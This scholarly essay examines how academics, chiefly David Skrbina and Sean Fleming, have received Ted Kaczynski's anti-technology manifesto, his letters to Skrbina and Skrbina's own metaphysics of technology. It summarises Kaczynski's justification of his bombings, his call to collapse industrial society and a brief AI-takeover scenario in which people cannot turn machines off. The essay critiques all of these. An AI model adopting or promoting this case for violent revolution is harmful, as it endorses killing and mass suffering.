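# David Skrbina and the academic reception of Ted Kaczynski's anti-technology philosophy

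## Kaczynski's manifesto and what scholars have found in it

Ted Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The FBI named the unknown bomber the Unabomber, after his first targets, universities and airlines. Kaczynski had a political aim. He held that modern technology is destroying human freedom, that no reform can prevent this, and that people should therefore bring down the whole industrial system. David Skrbina is a philosopher who lectured at the University of Michigan-Dearborn from 2003 to 2018. He began writing to Kaczynski in prison in 2003, helped to bring his collected writings into print, and later published his own theory of technology. Most scholarship on Kaczynski starts from his essay of about 35,000 words, "Industrial Society and Its Future", which most writers call the manifesto.

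### The bombings and the publication

Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan and taught at Berkeley for two years before resigning in 1969. In 1971 he settled near Lincoln, Montana, where he lived alone in a cabin. His bombings began in 1978. In December 1985 one of his bombs killed Hugh Scrutton outside the computer store Scrutton owned. Later bombs killed Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, the president of the California Forestry Association.

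In June 1995 he sent the essay to The New York Times and The Washington Post under the initials FC, as if a group had written it. According to the note the Post printed above FC's *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), he threatened to send another bomb "with intent to kill" unless one of the papers published the text. In return he offered to stop killing people, but The New York Times reported in *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (1995) that he made no firm promise about damage to property. Attorney General Janet Reno and the director of the FBI recommended publication, and investigators hoped a reader would recognise the author. The Post printed the essay on 19 September 1995, and the Times shared the cost.

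The hope was fulfilled when Kaczynski's brother David found the manifesto's turns of phrase in old family letters and went to the FBI. David's wife, Linda Patrik, had already come to suspect Kaczynski. Agents arrested him on 3 April 1996. His lawyers planned to argue that he was insane, which he refused to accept, and in 1998 he took a plea bargain for life without parole. He died in prison in June 2023.

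### The argument

Kaczynski opens *Industrial Society and Its Future* by calling the Industrial Revolution "a disaster for the human race", though he grants that it lengthened lives in rich countries. His complaint is mainly psychological. He argues that people need what he calls the power process, which means having goals, working for them, reaching a fair share of them, and having some autonomy in doing so. In his view, the struggle for food, shelter and safety met this need for most of human history, but industry has made bare survival easy for most people in rich countries, as long as they obey the organisations that provide for them.

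Kaczynski says people fill the gap with surrogate activities, pursuits they take up only to have a goal. He counts sport, hobbies, activism and most scientific research among them. His test is whether a person who had to spend most of his energy on staying alive, in ways that fully used his mind and body, would still feel seriously deprived if he never reached the goal. If he would not, the goal is a surrogate. Kaczynski thinks such goals satisfy few people for long, and he traces much modern depression, anxiety and aimlessness to a power process without real goals.

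Another source of strain is oversocialization, Kaczynski's word for training in social norms so thorough that a person feels guilty about ordinary impulses such as anger or favouring relatives. He uses the idea mainly to criticise what he calls leftism, a loose category that includes socialists, feminists and campaigners for minority or animal rights. He argues that leftists suffer from feelings of inferiority as well as oversocialization. In his view, they see themselves as rebels, but they take their principles of equality, nonviolence and helping the poor from their society and only accuse it of failing to follow them. Because the system needs orderly and interchangeable workers, he says, their activism helps it run. He wants an anti-technology movement to keep leftists out.

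Kaczynski has two arguments against reforming technology by keeping the good parts and dropping the bad. The first is that the parts depend on each other. Modern medicine, for example, needs chemistry, physics and computing, and these need the whole industrial economy. The second is that technology advances by steps that each look harmless. The car was optional at first, but cities then spread out around it until most people had no choice but to drive, a result nobody had decided on. Philosophers call the general claim the autonomy of technology: people can accept or refuse single devices, but the overall course of technical development is outside human control.

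Kaczynski applies the same reasoning to future intelligent machines. He argues that if computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and people let them make their own decisions, humans could lose control without the machines revolting. People would accept the machines' decisions because they gave better results, until society became too complicated for people to run. By then, Kaczynski writes, people "won't be able to just turn the machines off", because doing so would amount to suicide. If humans do keep control, he expects a small elite to hold it over a population whose work it no longer needs. The elite might let that population die out or keep it docile with hobbies and psychological treatment. Even if artificial intelligence fails, he expects genetic engineering and behavioural control to fit people to the system. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted from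 the manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and the computer scientist Bill Joy discussed it in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000).

Kaczynski concludes that only revolution remains, by which he means ending the economic and technological basis of society, whether or not a government is overthrown. He wants a small, committed minority to increase social stress and spread an ideology with "wild nature" as its ideal, so that people will let the system fall when it falters. He allows no competing goal. He admits that many people would suffer in a collapse but argues that a later collapse, or none, would be worse. He also uses the essay to explain the murders, writing that without them no publisher would have taken it and few people would have remembered it.

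### The first readings

Before publication, the FBI asked Kirkpatrick Sale to read the manuscript. Sale is a historian of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In his review, published in The Nation in September 1995, he found the prose wooden and the author ignorant of his predecessors, among them the American historian Lewis Mumford and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. But he thought the main point about industrialism was crucial and urged the newspapers to print the essay.

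In *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, his introduction to Kaczynski's first book, Skrbina (2010) called this review "largely inane". He replied that style and originality have no bearing on whether an argument works. He also thought the style was good, since Kaczynski defines his terms and writes for a general reader. On originality, he cited earlier doubters of technology, from Lao Tzu and Plato to Rousseau, Thoreau and Samuel Butler, and argued that these predecessors only strengthen Kaczynski's case. He thought Kaczynski was new in insisting that technology is the root of other problems and in explicitly calling for revolution, with practical plans for it.

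Skrbina is plainly right about style. But he passed over the passage of the review where Sale did take up the argument, which The Nation reprinted in 2015 under the title *April 3, 1996*. Sale accepted that reform might be insufficient, then asked what sort of revolution Kaczynski had in mind. Kaczynski allows that it might be a gradual and painless change of attitude, but he also wants the system's remains smashed beyond repair and takes the French and Russian revolutions as models. A reader who accepts every earlier step of the argument still does not know what to do or how many people the revolution would kill. Skrbina does not settle this in his introduction, where he calls violence a "potential but undefined aspect" of the revolution.

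A harsher critique came from people who shared Kaczynski's dislike of industry. *Fifth Estate*, an anarchist newspaper from Detroit, had criticised technology for years, and Sale had guessed, without evidence, that it had influenced the bomber most. David Watson wrote the paper's reply, *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), under the pseudonym T. Fulano. He found no trace of Kaczynski among the subscribers and said the paper would have rejected the manifesto as too long and too confused.

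Watson objects mainly to Kaczynski's idea of freedom. Kaczynski's free person is a Robinson Crusoe who feeds himself and owes nothing to anyone, so nearly everything people do together counts as a surrogate activity. Kaczynski also dismisses equality, peace and care for the weak as "industrial values". Watson replies that several of these values are far older than industry, and that people need them to resist technological domination. Watson also objects to the collapse Kaczynski calls for. Kaczynski warns of a future in which turning off the machines would be suicide, but Watson writes that people already depend on them and that "it is precisely this suicide that the Unabomber advocates." Kaczynski's answer is that an early collapse would do less harm than a late one. This is an empirical claim, but he doesn't estimate the harm from either.

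Watson also found a flaw in Kaczynski's excuse for murder. If the flood of media makes readers forget everything they read, as Kaczynski says, they will also forget an essay publicized by bombings, or remember only the bombings.

Most academic theorists avoided the manifesto, but Michael Weinstein, a political theorist at Purdue University, wrote about it while Kaczynski was still a suspect. Weinstein had ignored the text until a student urged him to read it, and then judged it the most profound work of social theory he had read "in the Clinton era". He was impressed by its forecast. As he read it, machines and organisations had to respect the limits of the human body before the twentieth century, but the system can now begin to redesign people to serve it better, until a human being is "a manufactured product". Weinstein knew the idea from science fiction and from other theorists, and valued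 Kaczynski for refusing to soften it. He also followed Sale in considering "wild nature" propaganda, a myth that Kaczynski offered to the public without believing in it.

### Where the ideas came from

All these readers had to guess at Kaczynski's sources, but Sean Fleming, a political theorist then at the University of Cambridge, could check them for his 2021 article "The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism" in the Journal of Political Ideologies. He used Kaczynski's papers in the Labadie Collection at the University of Michigan, which include a set of source notes that Kaczynski left out of the version of the manifesto he sent to the newspapers.

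UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes Fleming's summary of the manifesto as five claims: technology forms one self-perpetuating system outside human control; human beings are biologically and psychologically unfit for life in it; its growth will end in the destruction or total subordination of humanity; only its overthrow can prevent this; and leftist activism is a false rebellion and a distraction.

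He then traced the material to three main authors. Kaczynski took much of the first claim, and part of what he says about maladaptation and leftists, from Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954), which describes technology as a single force that spreads through every part of life by its own logic. Kaczynski based surrogate activities on the "survival-substitute activities" described by the British zoologist Desmond Morris. He developed the power process by combining Morris's idea of a "stimulus struggle" with the American psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, the passivity that follows when nothing one does makes a difference. Fleming (2024) adds in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* that oversocialization seems to come from the French biologist René Dubos.

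Several resemblances that critics had noticed turned out to be coincidence. Kaczynski had not read Mumford, the social critic Paul Goodman or the anarchist John Zerzan before he submitted the manifesto. Fleming found no evidence that he had read Freud, Rachel Carson or the economist E. F. Schumacher at all.

In his quarrel with Skrbina, Sale was right that the ideas had a long history. He was wrong if he thought Kaczynski knew none of it, because Kaczynski had studied Ellul closely. Skrbina claims that predecessors strengthen the case, but some strengthen it more than others. Ellul's agreement adds little, since Kaczynski got the idea from him. Mumford's adds more, because he and Kaczynski came to similar worries separately, though both could have made the same mistake.

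Archives can show what Kaczynski read and when, and often what motivated him, but they cannot show whether modern life deprives people of purpose or whether technical development is beyond control. Knowing that the power process comes from the work of Morris and Seligman tells a critic which research to examine, but the critic still has to examine it. Fleming did not set out to defend Kaczynski's ideas.

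His 2021 article also argued that Kaczynski had founded a new strand of radicalism and might become its "Marx". The most prominent of the groups he named is the Mexican organisation Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje, which began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011. The papers at Michigan are weaker evidence for this claim because they document Kaczynski's sources better than his influence on others.

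### Was Kaczynski an environmentalist?

Political scientists who study environmental activism have found a great deal of sabotage and almost no killing. Michael Loadenthal's dataset covers 11,562 illegal incidents between 1973 and 2010 that he associated with the environmental and animal rights movements. Only four were fatal. One was the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal rights activist, who said he had acted to protect Muslims. Kaczynski committed the other three. He is therefore the one real exception to the rule that environmentalists do not kill, if he was an environmentalist at all. Fleming treats him as a "crucial case" because how he is classified makes an unusual difference to that rule.

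Earlier writers had classified Kaczynski by the manifesto's vocabulary. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, for instance, read it as an attempt to rouse "like-minded environmental extremists". Fleming asked whether Kaczynski drew his ideas from environmentalist sources, and whether those ideas fit together as they do in environmentalist thought, with the same concepts at the centre. Kaczynski would be a clear counterexample if the answer to both questions was yes, and outside the category if it was no. A mixed answer would make him an eccentric environmentalist or a distant relation. Fleming used the Labadie papers, which include copies of journals and drafts that the FBI took from the cabin, and a second collection at Pennsylvania Western University that opened in 2021.

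Fleming first had to show that ideas had motivated Kaczynski at all. The defence had called Kaczynski a paranoid schizophrenic, while the prosecution had called him a vengeful killer who used politics as a cover, quoting a 1971 journal entry in which he gave his motive as "simply personal revenge". Fleming notes that in the same entry Kaczynski wants revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what it is doing to freedom, and predicts that people will deny this motive. Personal hatred may explain why he turned violent, but not why he targeted scientists and executives rather than private enemies.

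The papers are also evidence against Weinstein and Sale's view of wild nature. Kaczynski complained in a February 1969 letter to The Wilderness Society that managed wilderness would no longer be wild, and in a 1979 essay he defined wildness as whatever organised society does not control. He therefore cannot have invented the theme in 1995 to win over environmentalists. But he valued freedom from control more than untouched land. In a January 2004 letter to Skrbina, he wrote that he preferred abandoned wasteland, even after logging or mining, to a national park, because on wasteland a person can hunt, build a shelter and "get off the leash".

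Fleming then compared Kaczynski with the three movements in which other writers had placed him. Radical environmentalists, such as the American group Earth First!, believe that non-human life has value in itself, and tend to see nature as a web of cooperation. Kaczynski saw it as a violent struggle in which killing is normal, and this view helped him justify his own killing. He first heard of Earth First! in about 1987, nearly ten years into his bombing campaign. He wrote the group an essay, presented as advice, to try to shift its focus from defending forests to opposing computers and genetic engineering.

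Kaczynski called himself an anarchist in 1995, but in a letter to The New York Times that June he admitted he had just needed a label, and he later called the choice "a big, big mistake". He had read none of the classic anarchists. The one partial exception is Ellul, whom many people count as a Christian anarchist, but Kaczynski had not read Ellul's books on anarchism. Equality, which is central to anarchism, has no place in Kaczynski's scheme, and his reliance on a committed minority looked authoritarian to many anarchists. He fell out with Zerzan, who had defended him, over whether racism and sexism deserved attention alongside technology.

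The third comparison is with right-wing ecologism, which ties concern for nature to race or nation. The historian Peter Staudenmaier had likened the manifesto to the ideas of German conservatives such as Oswald Spengler, though he conceded that he could show no direct influence. Fleming found no sign that Kaczynski had read Spengler or the others Staudenmaier named. Kaczynski ridiculed fears of Japanese economic power and called nationalism a great promoter of technology. Right-wing ecologists want to limit population, but he told revolutionaries to have as many children as they could. In 2020 he wrote an essay against ecofascists, who had made a hero of him.

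Fleming concludes that Kaczynski was an anti-technology terrorist and at most "a second or third cousin" of environmentalism. He finds that "wild nature" is the only core concept with an environmentalist source. His historical argument about sources is very strong. Some of it depends on Kaczynski's own statements from prison about what he had and had not read, as Fleming acknowledges, but nothing in the papers contradicts them. His argument about conceptual structure is more debatable. Fleming's working definition covers any ideology centrally concerned with ecology or non-human nature, which could seem to include one whose stated ideal is wild nature. His best evidence to the contrary is a concession in the manifesto that rational planning might one day solve environmental problems. Kaczynski would still have wanted to destroy the system, because under such planning nature would not be wild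 and people would not be free. It is hard to imagine an environmentalist who would still want that once environmental problems were solved.

The rule that environmentalists are peaceful still holds after Kaczynski's case, but with a qualification. Self-described ecofascists carried out the mass shootings in Christchurch and El Paso in 2019 and in Buffalo in 2022. They may be better described as fascists, but Fleming warns that scholars cannot simply define environmentalism to exclude every killer. He thinks they should study each ideology as he studied Kaczynski's.

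Newer work has moved from Kaczynski to his successors. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) identifies three main groups behind current anti-technology violence: insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Two of these overlap with camps that Kaczynski disowned, which suggests that his readers accept his attack on technology but not his demand that opposing it be the only goal. Fleming's *Anti-Tech* (2026), a book on Kaczynski's ideas and their influence, is due on 15 December. According to the publisher's description, the manifesto's sales exceed those of Foucault, Freud and Nietzsche.

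## Kaczynski's letters to Skrbina and the book "Technological Slavery"

Nobody could question the manifesto's author when Sale reviewed it in 1995, but by 2003 Skrbina was able to, and Kaczynski answered him at length. In *On the Question of Technological Slavery*, Skrbina (2015) counts over 100 letters between them since that year. Extracts from nine of Kaczynski's letters, written between January 2004 and July 2005, fill almost a hundred pages of Kaczynski's collected writings. Kaczynski considered them the most important part of the book after the manifesto.

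### How the book came about

Kaczynski wrote the book, while Skrbina supplied the questions and an introduction. From 2006, Skrbina also spent two years helping to look for an American publisher, without success. Editions Xenia, a small Swiss firm, published the book in 2008 as *The Road to Revolution*. It printed a French edition and only 400 copies in English, and Skrbina says the book was not distributed in the United States. Feral House, a publisher in Washington State, brought out an enlarged edition in 2010 as *Technological Slavery*, with Skrbina's introduction. According to Skrbina, neither man made any money from it.

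In *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski (2010) complained that the Xenia edition was full of errors. He said he disliked the new title but accepted it to get a corrected text into print. He was also unhappy with the contents, which he called "an unorganized collection of writings". He had hurried because a federal prosecutor had proposed to confiscate his papers and new prison rules could have cut off his letters.

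Fitch & Madison, an Arizona publisher, issued revised editions in 2019 and 2022 that keep the letters but drop Skrbina's introduction. Kaczynski (2022) does not explain the omission in his prefaces to *Technological Slavery*, but there is no sign of a quarrel. He thanks Skrbina for questions that made him write down ideas he "had been incubating for years", and for tracing a remark of Einstein's.

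Kaczynski published only his own side of the correspondence, so Skrbina's objections survive as quotations and summaries in Kaczynski's replies. Many of these objections, especially those in favour of reform, came from Skrbina and a colleague whom Kaczynski never names, and a reader cannot tell how far the two agreed. Kaczynski also edited the letters for the later editions, and he warned that his 2016 book *Anti-Tech Revolution* overrides them wherever the two conflict. The extracts leave a good deal out. The letter of 23 November 2004 begins at its third part, and the remarks about wasteland that Fleming quotes from a letter of January 2004 are missing.

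### Bill Joy, old culture and population

Skrbina sent Kaczynski Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and asked what he thought of it. Kaczynski replied on 29 August 2004 that the essay was useful for its information about hazards and because a frightened technologist might persuade people who would not listen to Kaczynski himself. He was otherwise unimpressed. Joy hoped that scientists would adopt a strong code of ethics and expose abuses, and he cited the Dalai Lama on love and compassion. Kaczynski thought that anyone who expected results from "this kind of preaching" was out of touch with reality. By April 2005 he had softened a little. He wondered whether he was naive to think physical disaster less imminent than Joy and the astronomer Martin Rees did, since both men loved technology and had no motive to exaggerate its dangers.

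Skrbina also thought an anti-technology movement needed a positive vision of society. He seems to have wanted to keep the cultural achievements of Europe up to about the seventeenth century. Kaczynski answered that museums and libraries need curators, police and schools, so anyone determined to save them will be unwilling to let the system collapse. His own ideal was the nomadic hunter-gatherer band. He rejected the romantic version, in which nobody works more than three hours a day and the sexes are equal, but he thought most people would still find hunting more attractive than ploughing.

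He then conceded that a collapse would not bring back hunter-gatherer life. People will not starve for an ideology when they can plant crops, he wrote, so farming would continue wherever soil and climate allowed. This is awkward because he says in the same letter that pre-industrial farming societies often suffered famine, epidemics and exploitation. He expected most survivors to lead a life he thought unattractive. He had chosen the hunter-gatherer partly for effect, as the opposite extreme from modern life, and to that extent Sale and Weinstein were right to see propaganda in his ideals.

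In 2005 Skrbina objected that Kaczynski undervalued art, music, literature and religion. Kaczynski replied with a story his father had told him about a monkey that reaches into a bottle for a peanut. Its closed fist will not fit back through the neck, and a hunter catches it because it refuses to let go. Kaczynski argued that on the present course, machines will replace people or change them so much that nobody will care about the old masters. After a collapse, he argued, people would at least remain human and go on making art.

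Skrbina's most practical proposal was to work for a smaller population, at least as an "ancillary approach", because population growth "seems to drive the whole technoindustrial process forward". Kaczynski thought this was hopeless and that a smaller population would achieve nothing anyway. He argued that the American group Zero Population Growth had campaigned in his youth without result, and that a propaganda effort large enough to change the birth rate would cost billions. He added that even the Chinese government had had only limited success, though in a later note he accepted that its one-child policy had almost certainly slowed growth.

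Kaczynski's deeper answer was that population depends on technology, and not the other way round. Better farming lets more people live, he argued, but scientists develop computers and biotechnology because companies and states compete for power, and they would carry on if the population fell. This is a good reply to the idea that research would end with fewer people, but it does not show that the influence runs only one way. Kaczynski grants that population growth is an important stimulus to the economy, and a larger economy can pay for more research.

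Skrbina ended one letter by saying that there are "many roads to revolution". Kaczynski was not sure what he meant, but argued that a movement needs a single clear doctrine. His examples were Christianity, which demanded exclusive devotion while its rivals in the Roman Empire tolerated one another, and the Bolsheviks, who outlasted the larger and looser Social Revolutionary Party. Both movements succeeded, and to learn anything from them he would also have to count the strict sects and parties that vanished. The question of how a revolutionary movement should organise itself comes up several times in the letters, and Kaczynski keeps to the manifesto's preference for a small, committed minority.

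### Learned helplessness and freedom

When Skrbina brought up Nietzsche's "will to power", Kaczynski replied that he did not want to exalt it. The two main reasons he gave for writing about the power process were practical: it helped him explain leftists, and people are more easily roused against a present evil than a future one. He argued most fully that the idea is true in his letter of 12 October 2004, basing his argument on Martin Seligman's experiments on learned helplessness.

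In his account of the experiments, an experimenter repeatedly gives an animal a painful stimulus, such as an electric shock, and blocks every attempt to escape. The animal grows frustrated and then gives up. Even when the experimenter later leaves an easy way out, the animal does not take it. Successful effort can undo the damage, and an animal that has already learned that its efforts work resists helplessness better. The effect is mostly limited to the kind of task in which the animal learned it, but it spreads somewhat to others.

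Kaczynski argues that animals need successful effort to avoid depression, and that success requires the power to control events. Effort under another person's orders serves that person's goals, so the need for control seems to imply a need for autonomy. He cites a case from Seligman's book in which captive white-footed mice turned the lights down whenever the experimenters turned them up, and vice versa. He concludes that the power process is "not a luxury but a fundamental need". He wrote this from memory. After rereading Seligman, he acknowledged in an appendix that he had misreported the work on pigeons and rats, though he judged the rest of his summary sound.

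Skrbina had asked for a "core reason" why things were getting worse, and Kaczynski's first answer depends on this psychology. He argues that humans evolved as hunter-gatherers and are badly suited to modern conditions, above all because those conditions block the power process. He responds to the objection that people have never been freer by saying that they are free mainly where nothing practical is at stake. They can choose a religion, fly to Timbuktu or pay a surgeon to reshape their nose, but they cannot start a business without permits, and large organisations decide whether there will be a war or a nuclear accident.

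The experiments support part of this. An animal whose efforts never work may well stop trying, and it is reasonable to expect something similar in people. But for most people in rich countries, effort usually works. They do their jobs, get paid and buy food. Kaczynski complains that these successes are too easy or too trivial to count. The experiments he describes vary whether effort works, but not who chose the goal.

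In an introduction to the 1992 edition of his book, which Kaczynski quotes, Seligman wrote instead that technology and mass production had given many people more choice and so more personal control. He also reported a tenfold rise in depression over two generations, which he blamed mainly on a lack of attachment to anything larger than oneself. Kaczynski noted that if control protects people from depression and technology gives them more control, depression should have become rarer. He proposed that control helps only when it concerns something important and takes serious effort, and that modern technology mostly offers control that is unimportant or takes little effort.

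This is a decent hypothesis, and it would explain both of Seligman's observations. But Kaczynski says these two conditions are only implicit in Seligman's original theory, and they turn a theory of helplessness into the power process. He would need to test them separately.

The step to autonomy is weaker. Kaczynski calls it an "inconvenient fact" that people differ greatly in how much autonomy they need, and says that some seem to need none. He suggests that such people may adopt an authority's goals as their own, need only physical or routine effort, or have learned helplessness in thinking for themselves. The last explanation would make the need for autonomy impossible to disprove, because both wanting autonomy and not wanting it would count as signs of the need. The first weakens his argument more, because if people can adopt an employer's goals as their own, an ordinary job in a large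 organisation could satisfy them.

In November 2004 Kaczynski added evidence that hunter-gatherers suffered less from stress and depression. Most of it is anecdotal, as he admits. Gontran de Poncins found the Eskimos he lived with cheerful despite hunger and cold, and Schebesta, who met thousands of Mbuti pygmies in Africa, heard of only one suicide among them. Kaczynski also mentions a counterexample, the Ainu, whose anxiety about ritual often led to serious psychological disorders. Earlier editions cited a claim that ancient Greek and Roman writers hardly mentioned depression, but he withdrew it after learning that a Greek physician had described manic depression in the second century.

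Kaczynski contrasted these accounts with modern statistics, such as a finding that rates of major depression had risen in several developed countries since the 1940s. The statistics are better evidence that something has gone wrong, but they do not identify the cause. He told Skrbina in March 2005 that no one knew specifically why mental disorders were increasing, and that the link between depression and the power process was his "personal opinion".

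His argument about freedom does not depend on that opinion being right. Kaczynski wrote that the system might one day cure most mental disorders, but people would still be powerless, like a house-dog with a conscientious owner. He would prefer a hard but independent life. Many readers will find the comparison powerful, but it expresses a judgement about what makes a life good, which experiments on helplessness cannot settle.

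The second core reason, which does not depend on psychology, is that nobody can foresee a technology's ultimate consequences in time to prevent the harmful ones. The mistakes also grow as the tools become more powerful. This reasoning counts against Kaczynski's own remedy too, because a collapse of industry would be a larger experiment than any single invention, and he had told Skrbina that controlling conditions afterwards would be impossible.

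### Whether people can steer history

Skrbina and his colleague had cited democracy as an improvement that people brought about by their own action. Kaczynski disagreed, arguing that "objective" factors normally decide the large-scale course of history and that people rarely get the society they intend. He used the settling of the Americas as an example. Hunting bands lived in eastern Siberia, and a land bridge connected them to good land in Alaska. Some band was bound to cross eventually, whatever any particular band decided, and those who crossed could not have known that they were opening up two continents.

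Kaczynski argues that societies undergo a kind of natural selection. Customs that make a society stronger spread, either by conquest or because weaker societies copy them. He gives democracy as an example. It had been known since ancient Athens, and even seventeenth-century buccaneers elected their captains, yet it remained rare until Britain and the United States grew rich through industry. Other countries then imitated them, and the democracies won two world wars mainly through industrial might.

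This is a plausible account of why democracy spread when it did, but it is weaker as a general law, and Kaczynski himself gives counterexamples. He notes that a shared determination to avoid war has made aggression between Western European countries a losing strategy. In an appendix he adds that the Reformation might not have happened without Luther, nor the Second World War without Hitler. If agreement among countries can change which behaviour succeeds, an agreement to restrain a dangerous technology could in principle do the same. Kaczynski would reply that such agreements are very hard to reach worldwide, and he points to the failure of efforts to end war since the League of Nations. That is a serious difficulty, but it does not make the attempt impossible.

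He also allows that people can carry out their intentions for a whole society in three ways. Competent rulers can prolong an existing order, revolutionaries can hasten its breakdown, and a country can extend its order to new territory. His case for revolution depends on the second exception, which is not arbitrary, since destroying a complicated thing is usually easier than building one to plan. But this exception covers only the breakdown, and by his own theory revolutionaries will have little say in what follows.

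### The argument over reform

Instead of revolution, Skrbina and his colleague proposed a "general pattern" in which a technical problem arises and society eventually finds a compromise that reduces the harm to an acceptable level. Their four examples were slavery, political oppression, sanitation, and air and water pollution.

Kaczynski answered that slavery and oppression had lasted for thousands of years and often ended in war or revolt, as in Haiti and the American South. He accepted that humanitarians had worked to end slavery, but thought they succeeded only because slave economies were inefficient. In his view, sanitation improved because disease hurt the system as well as the people in it. He gave the example of a gravestone sculptor in his forties, who had written to him, to show how the system's interests could conflict with people's. A laser-guided machine had made the man's skills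 useless. Kaczynski thought society had dealt mainly with visible pollution, such as smog and stinking rivers, while mercury and industrial chemicals kept building up in fish and in the bodies of Arctic people.

Kaczynski concluded from this that reform is generally possible only where the interests of the system coincide with those of human beings. This claim is hard to test, because almost any successful reform can be counted afterwards as one that the system needed. He admits in a note that some reforms serve the system only because people would otherwise rebel, and gives the American civil rights movement as an example. This admission considerably weakens his claim, because it suggests that people who organise and press hard enough can apparently create the shared interest that reform requires.

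In March 2005 Kaczynski sent Skrbina seventeen reasons why reform would fail. One of the best is that a warning can come long before anyone acts on it. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius predicted the greenhouse effect in 1896, and by the time governments responded they could no longer avoid many of its consequences. Another is that people's standards change with their conditions. The English and Americans once kept their police forces weak because they saw them as a threat to freedom, and few respectable people think so now. Future generations might therefore feel free and dignified in a society that would horrify people today. This is a problem for Skrbina's pattern, which measures success by what people come to accept.

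Kaczynski thought nuclear weapons were perhaps the "star exhibit". He wrote that nearly every thinking person would prefer a world without them and that, unlike genetic engineering or intelligent computers, they offer no benefits at all, yet they have spread from country to country. The example shows that an obvious danger and wide agreement are not enough to stop them from spreading. But he later undercut it in a note, saying that fear of these weapons helped to stop major powers from fighting each other directly after 1945. Governments that believe this have a reason to keep them, so the example is less clear-cut than he suggests.

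Skrbina suggested a middle course in which people would seek "optimum levels of technology and social order". Kaczynski compared the choice to a light switch, because he thought people could only let the system continue or destroy it. He considered a theory of the best level useless because nobody had the means to apply it. He also corrected Skrbina's impression that he thought the time for reform had passed, saying that reform had never been a viable option.

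The colleague wanted the case for revolution proved "virtually beyond doubt". Kaczynski rejected that standard and asked whether the Western democracies had met it before they fought the Second World War. He argued that continued progress might lead to human extinction, the replacement of people by intelligent machines or a permanent loss of freedom, and that these outcomes were so much worse than a revolution that he did not need to be even 90 per cent certain. He is right that people must sometimes act on less than proof. But here, as in the manifesto, he does not estimate how much harm a collapse would do or how likely it would be to prevent the disasters he fears.

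In a letter of July 2005, Kaczynski responded to Ray Kurzweil, who had used the low life expectancy of pre-industrial Sweden, about 34 years, to show how grim life was before industry. Kaczynski pointed out that the average was misleading, because roughly 60 per cent of the children who reached the age of five lived to at least 50. His correction is fair, but by the same figures almost a third of children died before they were five.

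Skrbina had also asked why, if the danger was so urgent, other rational thinkers did not call for revolution. Kaczynski replied that some did see the danger, including Rees, who gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. He thought that convention, fear and hopelessness kept people from drawing his conclusion, and that many were afraid to live without the machines they depended on. He mentioned a woman in northern Michigan who hated the technological system and hoped for its collapse. After lightning knocked out the power at her cabin for three weeks, she wrote to him that she "grew to hate the night".

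## Skrbina's own theory in "The Metaphysics of Technology"

In his letters to Kaczynski, Skrbina mostly asked questions and raised objections. He saved his own account of technology for *The Metaphysics of Technology* (Routledge, 2015). Kaczynski had argued that industrial society is outside human control. Skrbina makes the much larger claim that the whole universe is a technical process and human machines are only its latest product.

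### Why technology would need a metaphysics

Most philosophers of technology now study particular devices and the settings in which people use them. Skrbina quotes several who say that they are not looking for an essence of technology, or that it has none. He sees a "conflict of interest" in their analytical approach because, he says, a technological society teaches that kind of thinking. He thinks people who apply it to technology will find a set of neutral tools, each with limited risks that someone can assess and reduce, and will never find a danger in technology as a whole.

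In its place he proposes "synthetic metaphysics", which asks what technology is, what it does and how people ought to respond. He wants to keep analysis but make it serve a broader, more speculative picture that includes value judgements.

The manifesto's example of the car supports Skrbina's point about single devices, because it shows how a society can change in ways that no study of one car would have predicted. But even if philosophers are biased against his theory, their bias is not evidence for it. Bias could explain why they had overlooked an essence of technology, if there is one, but a believer in any neglected theory could make the same complaint. Skrbina also considers it self-evident that some principles account for the order of the cosmos, and asks on what grounds anyone could deny that they are metaphysical. A physicist could accept that such principles exist and answer that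 they belong to physics.

### From craft to the cosmos

The word "technology" combines the Greek *techne* (making or craft) and *logos*, which can mean speech, reason or order. In a review for Philosophy in Review, *David Skrbina. The Metaphysics of Technology* (2016), Dave Seng of the University of Arizona explains how Skrbina uses these two words. Heraclitus and the early Stoics believed that a divine logos orders the cosmos and that it has both a mental and a material side. Aristotle separated human making from the workings of nature. Skrbina thinks Aristotle and Plato missed the connection because they did not live in a highly technological society and considered manual craft unworthy of philosophy.

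Skrbina sides with the Stoics, and the rest of his theory depends on one claim: "All coming-to-be is creation, and all creation is techne." When a star forms or an embryo grows, existing material takes on a new order, and he counts this as making in the same sense as building a ship. He thinks everything in the universe comes about this way, so he calls the universe a pantechnikon, a single process that creates order. As a panpsychist, he also thinks everything has some degree of mind, down to the smallest particles, so he can define technology as "mindful creation" without a human or a god to do the creating.

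He gave a more modern version in Richard Marshall's interview *metaphysics of technology and panpsychism*. As the universe expands, a widening temperature difference between matter and radiation drives the growth of complexity, as a heat engine drives a machine. Where energy is plentiful, matter settles into dissipative structures, such as flames, which keep their shape by using up the energy that flows through them. Atoms, stars, heavy elements, planets and living things appeared in turn, and people then began to make tools that themselves use energy. Skrbina concludes that the universe "strives for order".

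The sequence is mostly ordinary science, but Skrbina adds the idea of striving. A flame keeps its shape without aiming at anything, and it creates more disorder around it than it removes within itself. According to Seng, Skrbina holds that order prevails over disorder in the long run. But on the usual reading of thermodynamics, the energy differences that sustain such structures eventually even out.

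Skrbina's broad definition causes a separate difficulty. If all coming-to-be is technology, a forest is as technological as a power station, and the definition alone can't explain why only the power station is a threat. Heidegger's explanation was that modern technology was a fundamental break with what came before. Skrbina told Marshall that this view was one of Heidegger's mistakes.

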